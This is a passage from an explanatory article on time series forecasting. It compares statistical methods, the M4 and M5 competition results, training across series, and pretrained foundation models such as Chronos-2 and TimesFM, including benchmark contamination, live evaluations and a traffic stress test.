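The three machine learning methods in the table fitted the training data better than exponential smoothing or ARIMA, but their forecasts were worse. Seven of the eight statistical methods forecast more accurately than every machine learning method. The training errors are on a different scale from the forecast errors.

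The standard network had up to five inputs and 11 hidden units, which gives up to 78 weights and constants. It had roughly 60 to 100 examples to learn from, so its complexity ratio could be close to 1, where linear regression fits the most noise. The networks still lost, even though Makridakis and colleagues chose their preprocessing by its error on the test months, which should have made the networks look better than they were.

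### The M4 and M5 competitions

Makridakis organises the M competitions, in which teams forecast the same set of series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fourth, which covered 100,000 series and 61 methods. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' combination of simple methods. It used exponential smoothing for each series' own level and seasonal pattern, and a recurrent network trained across many series for the rest. However, a median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as Smyl's method, which makes its win less decisive.

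M5 was a clearer win for training across series. Teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 3,049 products in ten stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Including totals by store, state and category, there were 42,840 series. Teams could practise on an earlier 28-day period with a public leaderboard, but they received no feedback on the final period, so they could not tune their models to it.

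The strongest benchmark in M5 was exponential smoothing applied to each product in each store. Of 5,507 teams, 415 beat it, so at most about one in six of the 2,568 teams that submitted forecasts in the final phase did. The winner, YeonJun Im, had 22.4% less error than the benchmark. Im averaged models built with LightGBM, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third-place entry averaged 43 recurrent networks and had 20.2% less error than the benchmark. All of the top 50 methods learned across series. Before M5 began, *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) had predicted that the winning method would do so.

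Learning across series was not the only reason for these gains, because the winners also used prices, promotions and special events. Adding promotions and events to exponential smoothing made it 6% more accurate. The gains also depended on how much signal there was. The top 50 methods averaged 40% less error than the benchmark on total sales, but only 3% less on individual products, which sell irregularly and often not at all.

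Like tanh networks, decision trees produce forecasts that level off outside the training range. The second-placed team used a neural network's trend forecasts to correct its trees, and the fifth-placed team rescaled its forecasts to match the average sales of the last 28 days.

### Why learning across series helps

A shared model has more observations for each parameter. Take 50 shops with 60 months of data each, a noise variance of 1, and a regression with ten inputs. A separate regression for each shop has an extra error of 10 ÷ 49, or 0.204. If all the shops follow the same rule, one regression on all 3,000 observations has an extra error of 10 ÷ 2,989, or 0.003. If the rules differ, the shared regression learns the average rule, and each shop's distance from it adds to the error:

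| Squared distance of a shop's coefficients from the average rule | Separate regression | Shared regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.503 |

Sharing a regression helps less if the shops have the same weather and holidays. The shared regression also treats every shop alike, whereas a flexible network can use the lookback window to distinguish between kinds of shop. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that machine learning models trained across series are typically at least as accurate as models trained on each series separately, and need less computation.

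A shared model also learns which patterns are common. The coffee shop's true slope was −0.8, but its eight examples gave −0.93, with a standard error of 0.135. Suppose the slopes of thousands of similar shops average −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best compromise gives the shop's own estimate a weight of 69% and the average of the other shops 31%, which makes the slope −0.86. Training on many short records pushes a network towards such compromises, because they lower its average error.

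### How a time series foundation model forecasts

To use a time series foundation model, a forecaster gives it the history of a new series, called the context. It returns a forecast without any change to its weights, which forecasters call zero-shot forecasting. A typical model works as follows:

1. It rescales the context, usually with the context's own mean and standard deviation.
2. It cuts the context into pieces called tokens. TimesFM uses patches of 32 consecutive values, so a context of 512 values becomes 16 tokens. The original Chronos instead replaced each value with the number of the interval it falls in, which loses some precision.
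3. Attention layers compare the tokens and score how relevant each one is to the others. The scores become weights that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. A final layer turns the result into a forecast, often with several quantiles for each future step, and reverses the rescaling.

Chen and Wang explain that attention recalculates its weights for every window, so one frozen network can treat a seasonal series differently from a trending one. Some researchers interpret this as a form of statistical inference, in which the context updates expectations the network formed in training. Chen and Wang caution that this theory comes from outside time series. The theory assumes particular kinds of examples, while a forecasting context is a single path, often from a series that is changing.

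The models are small compared with large language models. Moirai 2.0 has 11.4 million parameters, Chronos-2 has 120 million and TimesFM has 200 million. TiRex, with 35 million, uses a recurrent network instead of attention.

### GIFT-Eval and the contamination problem

GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark of forecasting tasks from many fields. Chen and Wang collected its results as of 14 July 2026. For each of 97 tasks, they divided a model's quantile loss by the loss from repeating the last season's values, then took the geometric mean of these ratios:

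| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Last season's values | 1.000 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 0.912 |
| DeepAR, a recurrent network | 0.853 |
| DLinear | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS, a network without attention | 0.816 |
| Moirai 2.0, pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5, pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 0.485 |

Chronos-2 had about 41% less error than N-BEATS, the best of the models without pretraining. The table omits strong transformers such as PatchTST, and the pretrained models differ from the others in design and size as well as in training. Chen and Wang recommend comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining, which the table doesn't do.

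Pretrained models may also have been trained on the test data, a problem called contamination. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, report that the public collection used to train Moirai contains exact copies of two standard traffic datasets, PEMS-BAY and LargeST. The training collections of Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public, so outsiders can't check them for contamination. Bishi and colleagues also cite an audit that found all but a small fraction of benchmark datasets in at least one pretraining collection.

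The developers of the three pretrained models in the table reported no leakage of test data in their GIFT-Eval submissions. Chen and Wang point out that these reports are documentation, not an independent audit. Training on an earlier part of the same series is legitimate, because a forecaster would also have had that data. Training on the test outcomes would let a network recall a sudden jump that nobody could have forecast.

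The label "zero-shot" doesn't settle whether pretraining removes these problems. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that it means only that the weights stayed fixed. A model may still have seen related data in pretraining, or may look up similar series while it forecasts. They propose that leaderboards list what each model had access to and rank models with different access separately.

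### Tests on new data

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six pretrained models on two recently collected datasets. One counts vehicles at a junction in Iași, Romania, every second for two hours. The other records Poland's hourly electricity data over 17 months of 2024 and 2025. A third dataset, daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 since 1993, is not new. The errors are again sMAPE:

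| Series | Steps ahead | Pretrained model | ARIMA | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 | 17% (Chronos-2, TimesFM) | 22% | 32% (running average) |
| Vehicles | 1,800 | 28% (Chronos-2) | over 65% | over 35% (running average) |
| Electricity | 12 | 3.9% (Chronos-2, TiRex, Sundial) | 14% | 13% (running average) |
| Electricity | 672 | 6.4% (Chronos-2) | 19% | – |
| S&P 500 fund | 1 | 0.80% (TiRex) | – | 0.79% (last value plus drift) |
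| S&P 500 fund | 252 | 8.3% (TiRex) | 9.7% | 9.7% (last value plus drift) |

The electricity result is the strongest, but none of the simple baselines repeats the value from a day or a week earlier, the obvious comparison for electricity. The two-hour vehicle record has room for only two test windows of 1,800 seconds, so its long-range result is weak evidence. The advantage in forecasting the fund a year ahead could come from contamination of the pretraining data, since the fund's prices have been public for decades.

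Michael and colleagues also trained a PatchTST from scratch, with one layer and one attention head, using only the stretch of data before each test window. It did worse than the pretrained models. On the vehicle data at a horizon of 60 seconds, its error rose from 31.5% to 52% as the context grew from 180 to 2,460 seconds, which is what we would expect from a network that fits noise. TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% at a context of 1,260 seconds, then rose to 22.5%.

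Models that forecast accurately did not always give reliable ranges. Each model gave a range that should contain the actual value 80% of the time. At 1,800 seconds, 93% of the actual vehicle counts fell outside TimesFM's range, while the ranges of Chronos-2 and TiRex were close to correct.

### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Contamination can't affect a live benchmark, because each forecast comes before the outcome. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built one from public data such as air quality, river flow and cryptocurrency prices, and compared eight pretrained models with four classical methods in June 2026. The results cover only the ten of its 17 datasets that have complete data.

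The table gives each model's average rank among the twelve. Squared error measures the accuracy of single forecasts, while CRPS measures the accuracy of the whole range of outcomes that a model forecasts.

| Model | Rank by squared error | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
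| Last season's values | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Toto | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Most pretrained models beat the classical methods, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on contamination. But Toto did worse than all four classical methods by squared error, and TimesFM did worse than ARIMA by CRPS. The ranks don't show how large the differences were.

The pretrained models ranked very differently on fixed benchmarks and on live data. Chronos-2 came first by CRPS on three fixed benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval. On live data, Moirai 2.0 came first, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM fell towards the bottom. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to how well each model handles changing data. Their figures only partly support this, since Toto ranked second by CRPS but was one of the least stable models. In four weekly CRPS rankings that ran into late July, the top place moved between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and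 TabPFN-TS. Either the order changes within weeks or something in the scoring differed, so a month of live results is not enough to choose a model.

The models shared several failures. When fine-particle pollution rose sharply, several models predicted the rise but underestimated it. When the flow of the Potomac River fell quickly, all the models that Wen and colleagues plotted reacted too slowly. Forecasts of ocean waves faded towards a constant.

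### A stress test on traffic

Bishi and colleagues tested how two frozen models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, perform when conditions change. Using three traffic datasets with 1,248 sensors, they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter periods, and one group of sensors with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the error under the new conditions stayed the same or fell by up to 55%.

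Part of the explanation is the rescaling in step 1. Bishi and colleagues show that a model f that rescales each window in this way satisfies

f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b

for any positive a and any b. If a quiet weekend halves the traffic but leaves its daily shape alone, the network receives exactly the same rescaled input as on a weekday and its forecast halves too. The usual measures of distribution shift compare raw values, so they report a large change that does the model no harm. Here the largest measured shifts, between rush hours and quieter periods, came with lower errors.

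Of the shifts over time, the change from weekdays to weekends in San Diego caused the worst failure, although it was the smallest measured shift in its dataset. Chronos-2's error was 29% higher on weekends than on weekdays, and TimesFM's was 8% higher, although TimesFM's increase could be due to chance. The historical average was worse than both models on weekdays but better on weekends, with an error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes against 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM.

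Nearly all of Chronos-2's loss came on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2% higher. The length of the context probably explains this. The models received 512 readings, which cover five days and eight hours, and did not receive the date. From 8 a.m. on a Saturday, the context contains nothing from the previous weekend. By Sunday, the context includes Saturday. So Chronos-2 may have failed because it lacked an input, as in the office building example, and not because drivers had changed their habits.

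Neither shortening the context nor updating part of the model on each new window fixed the problem, and the updates raised Chronos-2's error to 27.8. But Graph WaveNet, a network trained on this road system, had a weekend error of 24.7 after training only on weekdays and 15.4 after training on a smaller sample that included weekends. A simple rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends also beat both frozen models over the full test period. Trained networks that use the links between sensors had lower errors than the frozen models on all three datasets.

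### What pretraining fixes and what it leaves

Pretraining helps most against fitted noise. A frozen network can't memorise the noise in a new series because its weights don't change, and its training data were too varied for the noise in any one series to matter much. It can still react to random movements in the context, and it can't find signal where there is almost none. The pretrained models did no better than a forecast of the last value plus drift when predicting the S&P 500 fund one day ahead.

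Pretraining helps with extrapolation more for some inputs than for others. Rescaling handles new levels and sizes, and varied training data cover many shapes that a single series would lack. Shapes that were rare in training remain a problem. For example, Chronos-2 underestimated exponential growth on SimpleTimeBench until its testers retrained it on series with such growth.

A changed pattern is the hardest case, as the coffee shop example shows. Suppose a model was trained only on shops whose customers stock up, with slopes around −0.7. In the first three months of the subscription scheme, sales of 115, 110 and 105 give an estimated slope of 1.0, while the true new slope is 0.8. Three months are so little evidence that the best compromise between this estimate and the training data, calculated as before, is −0.58. The training that improved the forecast under the old rule now keeps the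 estimated slope far from the true one.

If the training data had also contained shops that started such schemes, a model could have learned both rules, and one month of sales could be enough for it to switch to the new one without retraining. If a shop sells 120 bags one month and 115 the next, the old rule's forecast is off by 31 bags and the new rule's by 1, while the random parts are typically about 5. If the random parts follow a normal distribution, the new rule is then more than 10,000 times as likely as the old one, even if only one shop in a thousand starts a scheme in a given month.

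No amount of pretraining would have helped with the first month's forecast, because past sales contained no sign of the scheme. Pretraining also doesn't help with a change that no series in the training data went through, such as a crisis when the data covers only calm periods. Adding more series doesn't help if they all change together. If the 50 shops in the regression example follow one rule and all start schemes in the same month, with a squared change in coefficients of 0.5, the shared regression's extra error rises from 0.003 to 0.503.
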